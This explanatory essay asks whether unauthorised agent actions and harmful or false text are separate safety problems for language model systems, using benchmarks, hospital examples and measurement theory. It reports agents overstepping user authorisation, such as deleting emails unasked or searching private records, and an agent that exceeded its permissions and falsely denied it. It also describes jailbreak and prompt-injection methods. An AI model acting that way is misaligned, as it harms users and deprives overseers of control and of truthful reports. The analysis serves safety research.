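# Whether governance violations and content harms in language model systems are separate safety problems

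## Background: how language model systems are built and kept safe

A language model system is a language model together with the instructions, tools, filters and permissions that surround it in use. Examples include ChatGPT and an assistant that drafts a company's purchase orders and sends them to suppliers. A content harm is harm caused by what the system writes, such as an explanation of how to build a weapon or an invented fact. A governance violation is an action the system had no permission to take, such as paying an invoice that nobody approved, even if everything it writes along the way is true and polite. Whether these are separate safety problems affects how much of the work falls to the company that trains the model and how much to the organisation that connects it to its own records and bank accounts.

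### From writing to acting

A language model produces text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train the model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and acquires broad knowledge. In post-training, developers adjust the model for particular uses and reward the behaviour they want. The model is only one component of what people use. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Failures can start in the model or in other parts of the system, and developers can apply remedies to either.

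One of those parts is the system prompt, which an application's developer writes and the model reads before the user's messages. It usually gives the model a role, describes the available tools and sets some rules. Companies train their models to rank such instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, contains a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. The model learns this ranking in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

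Tools make the system an agent, meaning that it can take actions as well as write text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, explains how a tool call is handled. Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent a tool for creating orders. The developer first writes a description of the tool, with its name, its purpose and the values it needs, here a supplier and an amount. The model receives this description but not the code behind it. When an employee asks for forty chairs, the model can reply in prose or produce a structured block containing the tool's name and a value for each field. This block is the tool call, and no order exists until the company's software reads it and runs the operation. The software then adds the result to the conversation, and the model either calls another tool or writes a final answer. For a few tools, such as web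 search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, but the order of events is the same.

A language model produces tokens both when it writes text for a reader and when it makes a tool call, which a program then carries out. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) emphasize in *Mind the GAP* that people can filter or ignore harmful text, while a forbidden call may have irreversible consequences as soon as it executes. This contrast is a little oversimplified, since a patient who acts on a dosage the model invented cannot undo that either, and many tool calls only look something up.

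A second difference, which seems at least as important, is that people often cannot tell from a tool call alone whether it is wrong. An order for EUR 6,000 may be routine when a head of department asks for it but a violation when an intern does. Checking each call separately can also miss problems because, as Koch (2026) points out in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, an agent may look harmless at every step and still produce an unacceptable result when the steps combine.

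### Four places for a mitigation

A mitigation is any measure that aims to lower the rate or the damage of a failure. Developers can build one into the model through training. The main technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards outputs that human annotators prefer and penalises the others. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks and train the model to handle them. Anthropic also trains its models on a constitution, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants, though *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that outputs might not always adhere to it. The effects of training stay with the model wherever it is deployed, but training cannot include rules that the developer never knew, such as one company's list of suppliers.

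Changing the wording of the system prompt takes fewer resources because it requires no training. Cartagena and Teixeira compared three wordings. The neutral one instructed the model to use the available tools to help the user. A safety-reinforced version added that the model should verify, before any tool call, that the action was authorised and appropriate for its role. A tool-encouraging version instructed it to call tools proactively. Such rules affect behaviour only through the model's interpretation of them. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that keeps its behavioural limits in a text file and inserts them into every prompt. Ge classed those limits as a soft constraint that a well-crafted input can bypass.

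A guard model is a separate model trained to label the main model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Established guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma sort chat messages into fixed categories of harm. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes this as treating safety "as a property of text in isolation". Newer ones check actions, as in *StepGuard* (2026), where the guard inspects each proposed tool call and blocks any it labels unsafe before they run. A guard model learns its labelling from training, so it can still make mistakes. *StepGuard* reports that its guard could give too much weight to a sensitive-looking tool and too little to whether the user had authorised the action.

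Permission checks are ordinary code between the model and its tools that allows or blocks each call according to written rules, without any learned judgement. In Koch's worked example of a purchasing agent, the rule "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" becomes a comparison between a vendor's ID and a list, and any purchase above EUR 5,000 waits for human approval. Koch wants designers to specify, for every rule, the actor, the action, the resource, the condition, the resulting decision, the record it leaves and who is accountable. Such checks work when the rule is precise and software can look up the relevant facts before the action. They can't enforce the company's requirement that supplier rankings stay fair and contestable, so Koch leaves that to design, audits and human review.

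None of the four is reliable enough alone, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that developers may need to layer them. Its example of layering combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors, but includes no permission check. The report does list sandboxing, which limits what an agent can access, among its other safeguards.

### Refusals, attacks and scores

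Much safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If the model refuses too few, it produces dangerous output. Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the model declines a harmless request. For example, a nurse might ask which dose of a common painkiller is toxic and get no answer.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples including requests in Morse code, requests in languages that are rare in the training data, such as Swahili, and a harmful task split into innocent-looking questions. Many leading models resisted most of these methods when the report appeared in February 2026, but attackers kept finding new ones.

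In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as misleading the model by slipping malicious instructions into material it reads, such as a web page, document or email. Ge formalizes this by letting f(x, s) be the sequence of tool calls that an agent makes on input x when the system around it is in state s. The attacker appends an instruction δ to x, producing x′. The attack succeeds if f(x′, s) differs from f(x, s) and contains at least one call that the agent is not authorized to make.

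Under that definition, every successful injection is a governance violation, but OpenAI's definition is wider. In its example, a user asks an assistant to research a holiday, and a comment on a listing contains hidden instructions. These might lead the assistant to recommend the wrong listing, a failure of content, or to give away the user's credit card details, a failure of permission. The same attack can cause either kind of failure, depending on what the attacker wants and what the system can access. OpenAI expects some attacks of this type on AI browsers to persist, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

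Researchers measure safety with benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of requests plus a rule for marking the system's responses. The score is usually the share of responses that get a given mark. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts across finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. Their refusal rate is the fraction of responses that decline the request. A high rate is good on harmful prompts but indicates over-refusal on benign ones.

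Text and tool calls need different marking methods. For text, Gupta and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5, classify each response as a refusal or not. A second model agreed with it on 97.4 percent of 538 samples. Cartagena and Teixeira instead searched the text for phrases such as "I cannot", which takes less computing and is easier to reproduce, but the results depend on the list of phrases. Tool calls are easier to mark mechanically because they have a fixed format. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 short functions that check the tool's name and its values. One type flags a call when the field for an approval ticket is empty or contains something like "skip_approval". The functions also wrongly flagged 1.4 to 3.4 percent of the benign runs with tools, depending on the model.

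Such scores can mislead in two ways. First, a model that rarely calls tools will make few unsafe calls, and that alone will make its score look good. Second, Cartagena and Teixeira count a forbidden call as unsafe when the model attempts it, even if a permission check then blocks it. This is a sensible way to study a model, but the score indicates little about how much damage the whole system would do, because a permission check could prevent all of that damage without changing the score.

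### How the question arose

When most people used language models as chatbots, the harm researchers could observe was mostly in the text, so they studied that. In *Guardians and Offenders*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 372 studies from January 2022 to May 2025 and sorted the harms in them into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias. They searched for words like "toxicity" and "hate speech", so they were unlikely to find much about payments or database access, and their collection cannot show the balance of research across the whole field. Cartagena and Teixeira cite better evidence from a survey of 210 safety benchmarks. The overwhelming majority tested behaviour in text, and the survey identified none that scored refusals in text and tool calls together.

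Developers then gave the models tools. Ge describes this as a change from "conversational" to "executive" systems, which write files, run commands on a computer and use services that move money. The change brought permission failures, which existing filters were poorly suited to catch. For example, an innocent-looking document can lead an agent to send a file to the wrong address without any harmful language for a guard model to detect. Newer guard models built for agents mainly check whether the agent is performing a forbidden action, according to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026). However, *AdaGuard* (2026) still describes the established guard models as focused primarily on conversation and content.

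One view is that governance violations and content harms are separate problems that need separate fixes. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that text and tool calls are distinct kinds of output, that safety in one does not transfer to the other, and that tool calls need dedicated measurement and mitigation. Ge takes a similar view from an engineering perspective, treating the prevention of harmful text and the prevention of unauthorised tool calls as complementary tasks, both of which a complete system would perform. The reason for separating them is that their standards have different sources. A model can learn in training that instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in anybody's hands, but whether a particular employee may see a salary record depends on a contract, a law or a manager's recent decision. Ge concludes that more capable models are no substitute for enforced limits, because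 the correct limits depend on legal and contractual requirements, which training does not optimise for.

The other answer is that governance violations and content harms are two forms of the same problem. The same model chooses the words and the tool calls, and for both it has to infer what the people it serves want and what they would forbid. A model that did this well would decline to write the dangerous recipe and would request approval before making the unapproved payment. On this view, permission checks would still be worth having in case the model has not learned to do this well enough.

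OpenAI does not frame the question in these terms, but its approach leans towards this view. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, argues that models which take more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It applies one set of values to everything a model does. There is also some experimental support. In five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, all of which have newer successors, Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusing in words also helps predict unsafe tool calls, but they conclude that it explains only part of the gap between refusals in words and tool calls.

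## What counts as a governance violation and what counts as a content harm

Both views assume that people can tell a governance violation from a content harm. This is easy for an unapproved payment or a recipe for nerve gas, but harder for a leaked diagnosis or a chatbot that misstates its owner's refund policy.

### Two definitions

A governance violation is any act by the system that breaks a rule or exceeds a permission set for it, even if its output is good. The two main forms of content harm are dangerous output, which is text that helps or encourages someone to do serious harm, and false output, which is text that states untrue things, including invented facts, as if they were known.

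*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) expresses the contrast in symbols. If *a* is something the system does, its content harm is h(out(*a*)), a function of the emitted text alone. An action is over-privileged when auth(*a*), the authority it uses, is not contained in A, the authority the user granted (auth(*a*) ⊈ A). Li and Zhao give the example of a tool call that deletes user account 7731. The text of the call is harmless, but whether the deletion is right depends on A, which the text does not include.

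What A contains is easier to see in a particular system. Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that reads medical records through a tool and answers patients in writing. It may open the record of the patient who is signed in, and nobody else's. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, divide such a boundary into data, tools, scope and time, and the assistant could cross it in each respect:

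- **Data:** it opens another patient's record.
- **Tools:** it uses a prescribing tool that staff left connected by mistake.
- **Scope:** it moves an appointment when the patient only asked when the appointment was.
- **Time:** it goes on checking the record after the patient has signed out.

Whether an action is a governance violation also depends on who requested it. Suppose a patient uploads a referral letter containing a prompt injection that makes the assistant send her record to an outside clinic. Even if the hospital allows the assistant to send records to clinics, this transfer is unauthorized because nobody entitled to request it did so. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) judges every action against an "execution context", which includes the user's request, the history of the run, the sources the system can trust and a map of who may access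 which data. Permission, as used here, depends on all of these.

### A two-way test

Siu and colleagues point out that two runs can contain the same action and the same content, yet only one is a violation, because the contexts differ. Comparing such runs is half of a test for telling governance violations from content harms. The other half keeps the context fixed and varies the content.

A failure is a governance violation if granting the missing permission would remove it, with the output and everything the system did unchanged. It is a content harm if correcting only what made the text false or harmful would remove it, with the permissions unchanged. Each test applies separately to the original case.

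A patient asks the hospital assistant how long people usually need before they can walk unaided after a knee replacement. The assistant opens the records of forty other knee patients, which the hospital has not approved for this use, and gives a correct average that names nobody. The same answer would have been fine if the hospital had approved the records for this use. This is purely a governance violation because the fault lies in opening the records, which rewording the answer can't undo.

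Another patient asks how often to take a drug. The assistant opens her own record, which it is allowed to do, and finds a prescription for one tablet a week, but it tells her to take one a day. This is purely a content harm, because correcting the answer would make it safe and giving the assistant more permissions would not.

In a third conversation, someone gives a patient's name, claims to be her brother and asks what is wrong with her. The assistant accurately tells him her diagnosis. The reply would have been proper if the patient had listed him as a contact, or if it had left out the diagnosis. Because changing either the permissions or the content alone would have made the reply proper, the case is both a governance violation and a content harm.

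The test can also start from a case in which the assistant does nothing wrong, such as reading a patient's own record with permission and telling her the right dose. The same answer would result from a governance violation if the assistant did not have permission to read the record, and it would be a content harm if the dose were wrong.

| What the assistant does | Grant the permission, keep the output | Keep the permission, correct the output | Class |
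|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly from records it may not open | Failure disappears | Failure remains | Governance violation |
| Gives a wrong dose from the patient's own record | Failure remains | Failure disappears | Content harm |
| Tells a stranger a patient's diagnosis | Failure disappears | Failure disappears | Both, in a single act |
| Gives a wrong dose based on a record it may not open | Failure remains | Failure remains | Both, as two failures |
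| Gives the right dose from the patient's own record | No failure | No failure | Neither |

A correct answer drawn from forbidden records is a realistic case, even though nobody seems worse off, because hospitals already face the same problem with human staff. In 2023 Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state agreed to pay $240,000 to settle an investigation into allegations that security guards had opened the medical records of 419 people without permission. The announcement by HHS, the US health department, describes this as snooping and does not mention the guards telling anyone what they saw.

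Agents can also exceed what a user has authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a woman who asks an agent which of her emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list but has already archived and deleted some messages itself. The messages were unimportant, but she didn't get to decide whether to remove them. The paper's benchmark has 286 tasks, each specifying what the user asked for, what counts as completion and which acts fall outside the request. Completion and authorisation are judged separately. The paper tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, some of which now have successors. The agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs, and they completed the task in most of the runs where they overstepped.

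Zhang and colleagues also built 91 pairs of tasks in which overstepping would directly harm someone's safety or privacy in one task but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs when it would cause such harm and 20.8 percent when it would not, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The tasks derive from incidents in which agents had overstepped, so these rates probably don't indicate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. But they show that a benchmark that counts only harmful consequences would miss many violations.

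Cao and colleagues found the same pattern with a different design, a stress test that put a tempting shortcut in every task. In their example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact details it needs, but searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The email itself is harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.6, since succeeded by Sonnet 5, completed the task in 92.3 percent of runs, but completed it while staying within its boundary in only 39.9 percent.

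### Hard cases

Li and Zhao list leaked secrets among the content harms, next to toxicity and instructions for wrongdoing, but this seems to conflict with their own definition. They argue that disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it. That is not true of a diagnosis, which the patient is entitled to hear and a stranger is not. In US health-privacy law, the eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions* defines a breach as the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information "in a manner not permitted" that compromises its security or privacy. An organisation arguing that an unpermitted disclosure was not a breach has to consider, among other things, who received the information. The regulation also exempts some accidental disclosures between colleagues who are both authorised to see such information, provided it is not passed on.

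A privacy leak therefore seems best classed as a governance violation that causes harm through text. Calling it both a governance violation and a content harm is still useful for prevention, because a filter on outgoing messages could stop the leak if it could identify the reader.

A governance violation can occur in text alone, and a content harm can occur in a permitted tool call. Suppose the hospital adds a line to the system prompt forbidding medical advice, and a patient asks whether she can take paracetamol with her amoxicillin. The assistant correctly tells her that she can. The reply is accurate and safe, but by the test it is a governance violation because the system prompt forbids it. Now suppose the assistant is authorised to send repeat prescriptions to the pharmacy and enters the wrong dose in an order. The tool call is permitted, and the harm is in its content.

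*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured violations that consist only of words. The researchers gave language models 21 narrow jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments, and told them to refuse unrelated questions. They then asked the models harmless exam questions on other subjects. The 20 open-weight models, all from 2025 or earlier, failed to refuse 12 percent of these questions on average, and 71 percent when the researchers disguised them as part of the job. The paper's conclusion that an agent which answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control" is probably too strong. If a scheduling assistant answers a physics question against its instructions, that is some reason to worry about whether it will follow its other instructions, but it is not evidence that it would open the wrong record.

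They also mention Air Canada's chatbot as a warning of where such failures lead, but that is a different kind of case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the web page it linked to, the discount was not available once travel was complete. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, and the airline later refused the reduction. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model.

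The Air Canada case is a content harm, specifically a false output. The chatbot was there to answer questions like this one about travel with the airline. It did not cause the loss by exceeding its permissions, and a correct answer would have prevented the loss. Its answer would also have been true if Air Canada had allowed late applications, but that would have changed the fare policy rather than what the chatbot was allowed to do.

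The tribunal's reasoning fits this reading. It considered whether the statement was "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading", whether the airline had taken reasonable care and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, and it did not need to decide what Air Canada had authorised the chatbot to promise. The airline argued it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. If the chatbot had been able to issue refunds and had issued Moffatt one against the fare policy, that would have been a governance violation.

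Some incidents involve both a governance violation and a content harm. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had exceeded its permission and then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The hospital assistant could do the same by opening a record without permission and then telling the patient that it had not. Either failure could occur without the other, since the assistant could admit to unauthorized access or falsely deny access that was permitted. The combination is worse than either failure alone because anyone who checks only the conversation will find a reassuring statement and no sign of the access. The log of tool calls would show the access and therefore that the denial was false.

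### The objection that every harm breaks a rule

Companies that sell access to language models already have written policies that prohibit most content harms. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, summarises OpenAI's usage policies and lists recommending medications or dosages among the prohibited uses. By that standard, the hospital assistant broke a rule when it gave the wrong dose, and it would also have broken the rule by giving the right one. Researchers sometimes build such policies into their measurements. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the language model that scores responses is given OpenAI's list of prohibited uses and assigns the worst score to any response that fully carries out an instruction violating them. The hospital could cover false output by adding a rule that the assistant must not give patients incorrect information.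 Every content harm would then also be a governance violation, so the two would not be separate classes.

A hospital can give its assistant the same rule that a usage policy sets for users, so it doesn't help much to answer that usage policies bind a model's users rather than the model.

Governance violations and content harms differ in what someone must know to detect them. To establish that a medical assistant opened the wrong patient's record, an inspector needs the tool call, the identity of the signed-in patient and the access rule. The inspector doesn't need to know any medicine, or even read the assistant's answer. If the assistant gave a wrong dose, the inspector can establish this only by understanding the answer and knowing the correct dose. A rule against incorrect information wouldn't change this, because the inspector would still need to know whether the information was correct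 to tell whether the assistant broke the rule.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) represents a checkable rule as a structured record with fields for subject, action, object, effect, condition and evidence, much like the fields Koch wants designers to fill in. The hospital's rule might read: the assistant (subject) may not (effect) open (action) a medical record (object) if it belongs to anyone other than the signed-in patient (condition), as shown by the login session (evidence). A short program can check this by comparing the patient number on the medical record with the one in the login session, but no similar structured record exists for "the reply must be true".

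Others draw a similar line. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) separates governing what a system does from governing what it writes. If a program declares an intended action as structured data, a check only has to look up whether the program has the required capability. A content filter has to decide whether text is harmful, reveals something private or is factually wrong, and McCann argues that no finite set of rules covers those properties in ordinary language. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes conventional model safety as whether a response is aligned, safe and truthful, and agent safety as whether an action is properly authorised and bounded.

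Cao and colleagues split the scoring in their benchmark along this line, much as Gupta and colleagues did. Code checked the tool calls, and a language model judged whether the agent had done its task.

### Where the reply fails

Many rules depend on the meaning of what the assistant writes. Breaking the rule "Do not give medical advice", for example, is a governance violation by the two-way test, yet nobody can detect the breach without understanding the assistant's response. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Single-Policy* that this rule does not state when it applies. They rewrote such rules with an explicit trigger, scope and effect, which made them easier to compare, but they still used a language model to judge whether a chatbot had complied.

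Test results suggest that rules about meaning are also hard to follow in combination. In one example, a chatbot may describe products but not give personal medical advice, and a customer asks a question that calls for both. Five models, the best of which was GPT-5.5 (since superseded), made errors on 2 to 4 percent of questions that involved a single rule. When one reply had to satisfy several rules, error rates rose to between 16 and 49 percent.

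Rules about dangerous output have the same difficulty. A sample policy in *PL-Guard* (2026) instructs a model to refuse requests for "actionable instructions to cause harm" but to allow fiction, history and journalism that contain no such guidance. To apply it to a chapter of a thriller, someone has to judge whether the poisoning in the plot would work. Detecting dangerous output requires the same judgement, so for this policy the objection is right and the two classes coincide.

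Other rules are unwritten. The woman who asked which emails she could delete never told the agent not to delete them, but her request implied that limit, and a person would be expected to see it. Cao and colleagues likewise define their boundaries partly by "implicit professional norms". Detecting violations looks straightforward in both benchmarks because the researchers had listed the forbidden acts in advance. A company that deploys an agent has no such list for every request its employees will make, so somebody or something has to interpret each request before the agent's actions can be compared with its limits.

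Code can also catch some false output, which is another problem for the reply. If the hospital requires its assistant to enter doses in a form, a program can compare "once a day" in the form with "once a week" in the prescription. This check is as mechanical as checking whose record the assistant opened. The example also shows that Li and Zhao simplify when they treat content harm as a function of the text alone. "One tablet a day" is correct for one patient and dangerous for another, and a program cannot tell which without the prescription.

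The two-way test sorts failures by the standard they fall short of, either a permission or the truth and safety of the text. The reply to the objection sorts them by what it takes to find them. Both methods give the same answer for a tool call under a precise written rule, but they give different answers for a rule about what the system may say. The forbidden advice about paracetamol is a governance violation under the two-way test, but finding it requires reading the text. The claim that governance violations need their own mitigation is therefore much stronger for opening records and sending payments than for giving advice.

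### Whether dangerous and false output belong together

A wrong drug dose is harmful because it is inaccurate, whereas errors in a nerve agent recipe would usually make it safer. Someone who asks for the recipe gets what they wanted and other people suffer for it, but a patient given the wrong dose wanted the truth and is the one harmed. *Do No Harm?* separates the two problems in its subtitle, which names hallucination (invented facts) and abuse by particular actors.

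The remedies differ too. A model should withhold the information when it recognises a dangerous request, but when it is about to invent a dose, it should look up the correct one or admit that it does not have the answer. Refusing would prevent both harms, but a model that refused questions about doses would constantly refuse ones it should answer. Whether models that refuse well are also truthful is a statistical question, so it can't be answered from the definitions alone.

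The harm from false outputs and dangerous outputs comes from what the text says. An output can be both false and dangerous, as when someone asks a model to write false claims about a vaccine to frighten parents.

The two-way test treats false and dangerous output somewhat differently. No permission can make a false statement true, so false output is the clearest case of a content harm. Dangerous output is less clear, because permission can make it legitimate. Code that breaks into a company's network is dangerous in a thief's hands but legitimate when used by a tester the company has hired to look for weaknesses. Permission changes the verdict here much as it does for the leaked diagnosis. Some dangerous output is therefore closer to a governance violation than false output is, and "content harm" is best understood as a loose grouping of two problems. A hospital cannot judge whether a model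 will get a dose right from evidence that training made it refuse more requests for weapons recipes.

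## What it would mean for the two to be separate problems

Two problems can be separate in one sense but not in another. Heart disease and lung cancer have different definitions, and a patient can have either without the other. But smoking causes both, so people with one are more likely than average to have the other. A surgeon would call them separate problems because they are treated with different operations, but an anti-smoking campaigner might not, because giving up smoking lowers the risk of both.

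Governance violations and content harms could be separate in at least five senses:

- They have different definitions.
- Across models, the rate of one is uncorrelated with the rate of the other.
- Either can occur without the other in the same model.
- They have different causes.
- They respond to different mitigations.

Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for another, though the two are easy to confuse. A researcher who finds that models' scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated can't conclude from this that each failure needs its own fix. The two-way test, which asks whether a permission or a correction would remove a failure, supports only the claim about definitions. That claim is fairly weak by itself. A hospital could treat wrong doses given in the morning and wrong doses given in the afternoon as two clearly defined classes, but nobody would expect them to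 need different remedies.

### Scores across models

Psychologists met this problem when they tried to show that a new test measured something new. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) set two requirements. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). To check both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. Two measures of one trait should correlate clearly above zero, more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method, and preferably more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method. The pattern of correlations among the traits should also look similar across methods.

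Many tests fail to show that the trait they are meant to measure is separate from others. In data from 1936, three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with a test of general mental alertness that used the same kind of task. Campbell and Fiske found no support in these data for social intelligence as a separate dimension.

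The same check is difficult to apply to language models because researchers usually measure governance violations in tool calls and content harms in text, and score the two differently. If the scores are uncorrelated, that could be because the failures differ or because the methods do. A fair comparison also needs governance violations in text, such as forbidden advice, and content harms in tool calls, such as a wrong dose in a permitted order.

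Suppose researchers measured governance violations and content harms, in both text and tool calls, across many models. If governance violations in text correlated at 0.6 with governance violations in tool calls, while governance violations and content harms within tool calls correlated at only 0.2 (both numbers are invented), governance violations and content harms would look like separate problems. If the two correlations were swapped, the division that mattered would be between text and tool calls.

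Campbell and Fiske also point out that researchers can show a trait to be distinct only from the traits they compare it with. Content harm is a loose grouping that includes dangerous output and false output, so governance violations would need to be compared with each separately.

Correlations across a small set of models are also unreliable, including those near zero. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used these ideas to compare agent-safety benchmarks and found that a correlation of −0.64 between two scores across seven models became +0.02 across 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They did not find a link between safety scores and success at ordinary tasks, but they caution that this does not establish discriminant validity.

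### One failure without the other

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries affect people's abilities, have a stricter test, which Hans-Lukas Teuber defined in 1955 (Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*). It requires one patient who performs normally on a first task but badly on a second, and another patient, with damage elsewhere in the brain, who shows the reverse.

In the best-known pair of patients, HM could not commit new events to long-term memory after brain surgery, but he could still repeat six digits in order. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. KF's case counted against the leading theory at the time, which held that everything entered long-term memory through short-term memory, so damage to short-term memory should have impaired long-term memory too.

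HM alone would have been weaker evidence, because forming long-term memories might be the more demanding task, and mild damage to a single memory system could impair it first. Davies gives the simpler example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would infer from this that the brain has separate systems for the two.

By this standard, the hospital examples in the previous section are weaker evidence of separate problems than they may seem. They show one assistant producing each failure without the other, but a typist can misspell one word in one letter and a different word in the next without having two spelling faculties. Double dissociation compares lasting changes in performance, so the equivalent for models would be one change that raises the rate of governance violations but not content harms, and another that raises the rate of content harms but not governance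 violations.

Even that can mislead if both changes weaken the same ability to different degrees. A comparison avoids this problem if each version of an assistant does better on one kind of failure and worse on the other. Suppose one version commits governance violations in 4 percent of runs and content harms in 9 percent, while another has rates of 10 and 3 percent (again invented). If having more of a single quality, such as general carefulness, never makes either rate worse, that quality alone cannot explain the difference, because the version with more of it would do at least as well on both.

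Even a double dissociation would leave other explanations open. Chater and Ganis (1991) give an example from outside psychology. Some blisters on the hand make it impossible to throw a javelin but hardly affect climbing a rope, and blisters in slightly different places do the opposite. This is a double dissociation, but the same hand does both jobs. A model could likewise use mostly the same machinery to choose words and tool calls, with each task depending a little more on different parts of it. Davies treats double dissociation as evidence that can favour one theory over another without ruling out every alternative, and that seems right here too.

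### Different causes

Near-decomposability, which Simon (1962) developed in *The Architecture of Complexity*, is a useful standard for judging whether governance violations and content harms are separate problems. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups that interact strongly within each group and weakly, though not negligibly, between groups. This standard is more useful than the stronger one of having no causes in common, which is too much to ask of two failures of one system.

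Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room reaches an even temperature within hours, almost regardless of the other rooms, while the whole building takes days. Simon wrote the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles as a matrix. When each room's cubicles are grouped together in the matrix, the large values form square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is smaller than a chosen limit, ε.

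For the hospital assistant, an out-of-date list of who may see which record would cause governance violations but have little effect on dose accuracy. A gap in the model's knowledge of drugs would cause wrong doses but have little effect on access. Misunderstanding what a patient wants could cause either. Whether the two problems are nearly decomposable depends on what share of failures comes from such misunderstandings rather than from causes that mainly affect one problem. This is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no answer requires choosing a threshold, ε.

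Simon's result also depends on time. In the short run each room behaves almost independently, while in the long run each responds to the average state of the others. Mitigations could behave similarly. A new filter on the assistant's replies might leave its tool calls unchanged at first, but if the developer trains the next model on conversations that passed the filter, both the replies and the tool calls of that model could change.

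Weak links can also matter in the short run if small causes have large effects. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post about Simon's later work, identifies this kind of non-linearity as a problem for near-decomposability. A hospital's AI assistant might very rarely include a password in a reply, but one such reply could let an outsider make the assistant open thousands of records.

### The mitigation table

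Causes inside a model are hard to observe, but anyone who runs a system can change it and count the failures. The psychologist Saul Sternberg used this idea to develop a method for dividing a mental process into parts. *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (Sternberg, 2003) treats two parts as separate if each can change independently of the other. To show this, an experimenter needs one manipulation that changes the first part but not the second, and another that does the reverse.

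A mitigation table has a row for each mitigation and two columns, the first for the rate of governance violations and the second for the rate of content harms. Each cell records the change that the mitigation causes in that rate. The first row is a mitigation aimed at governance violations and the second is one aimed at content harms, so the intended effects are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. If the two problems need separate fixes, each mitigation should greatly reduce the rate it targets and have little effect on the other.

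The numbers in this example are invented. Without mitigations, a company's assistant commits governance violations in 10 percent of runs and causes content harms in 5 percent. The company first tries only a permission check, then only a guard model on written replies.

| Mitigation | Change in governance violations (from 10%) | Change in content harms (from 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | −8.0 points | −0.2 points |
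| Guard model on written replies | −0.3 points | −3.5 points |

The permission check removes 80 percent of governance violations but 4 percent of content harms, while the guard model removes 70 percent of content harms but 3 percent of governance violations. These results would strongly support separate fixes if the 4 and 3 percent effects are really that small.

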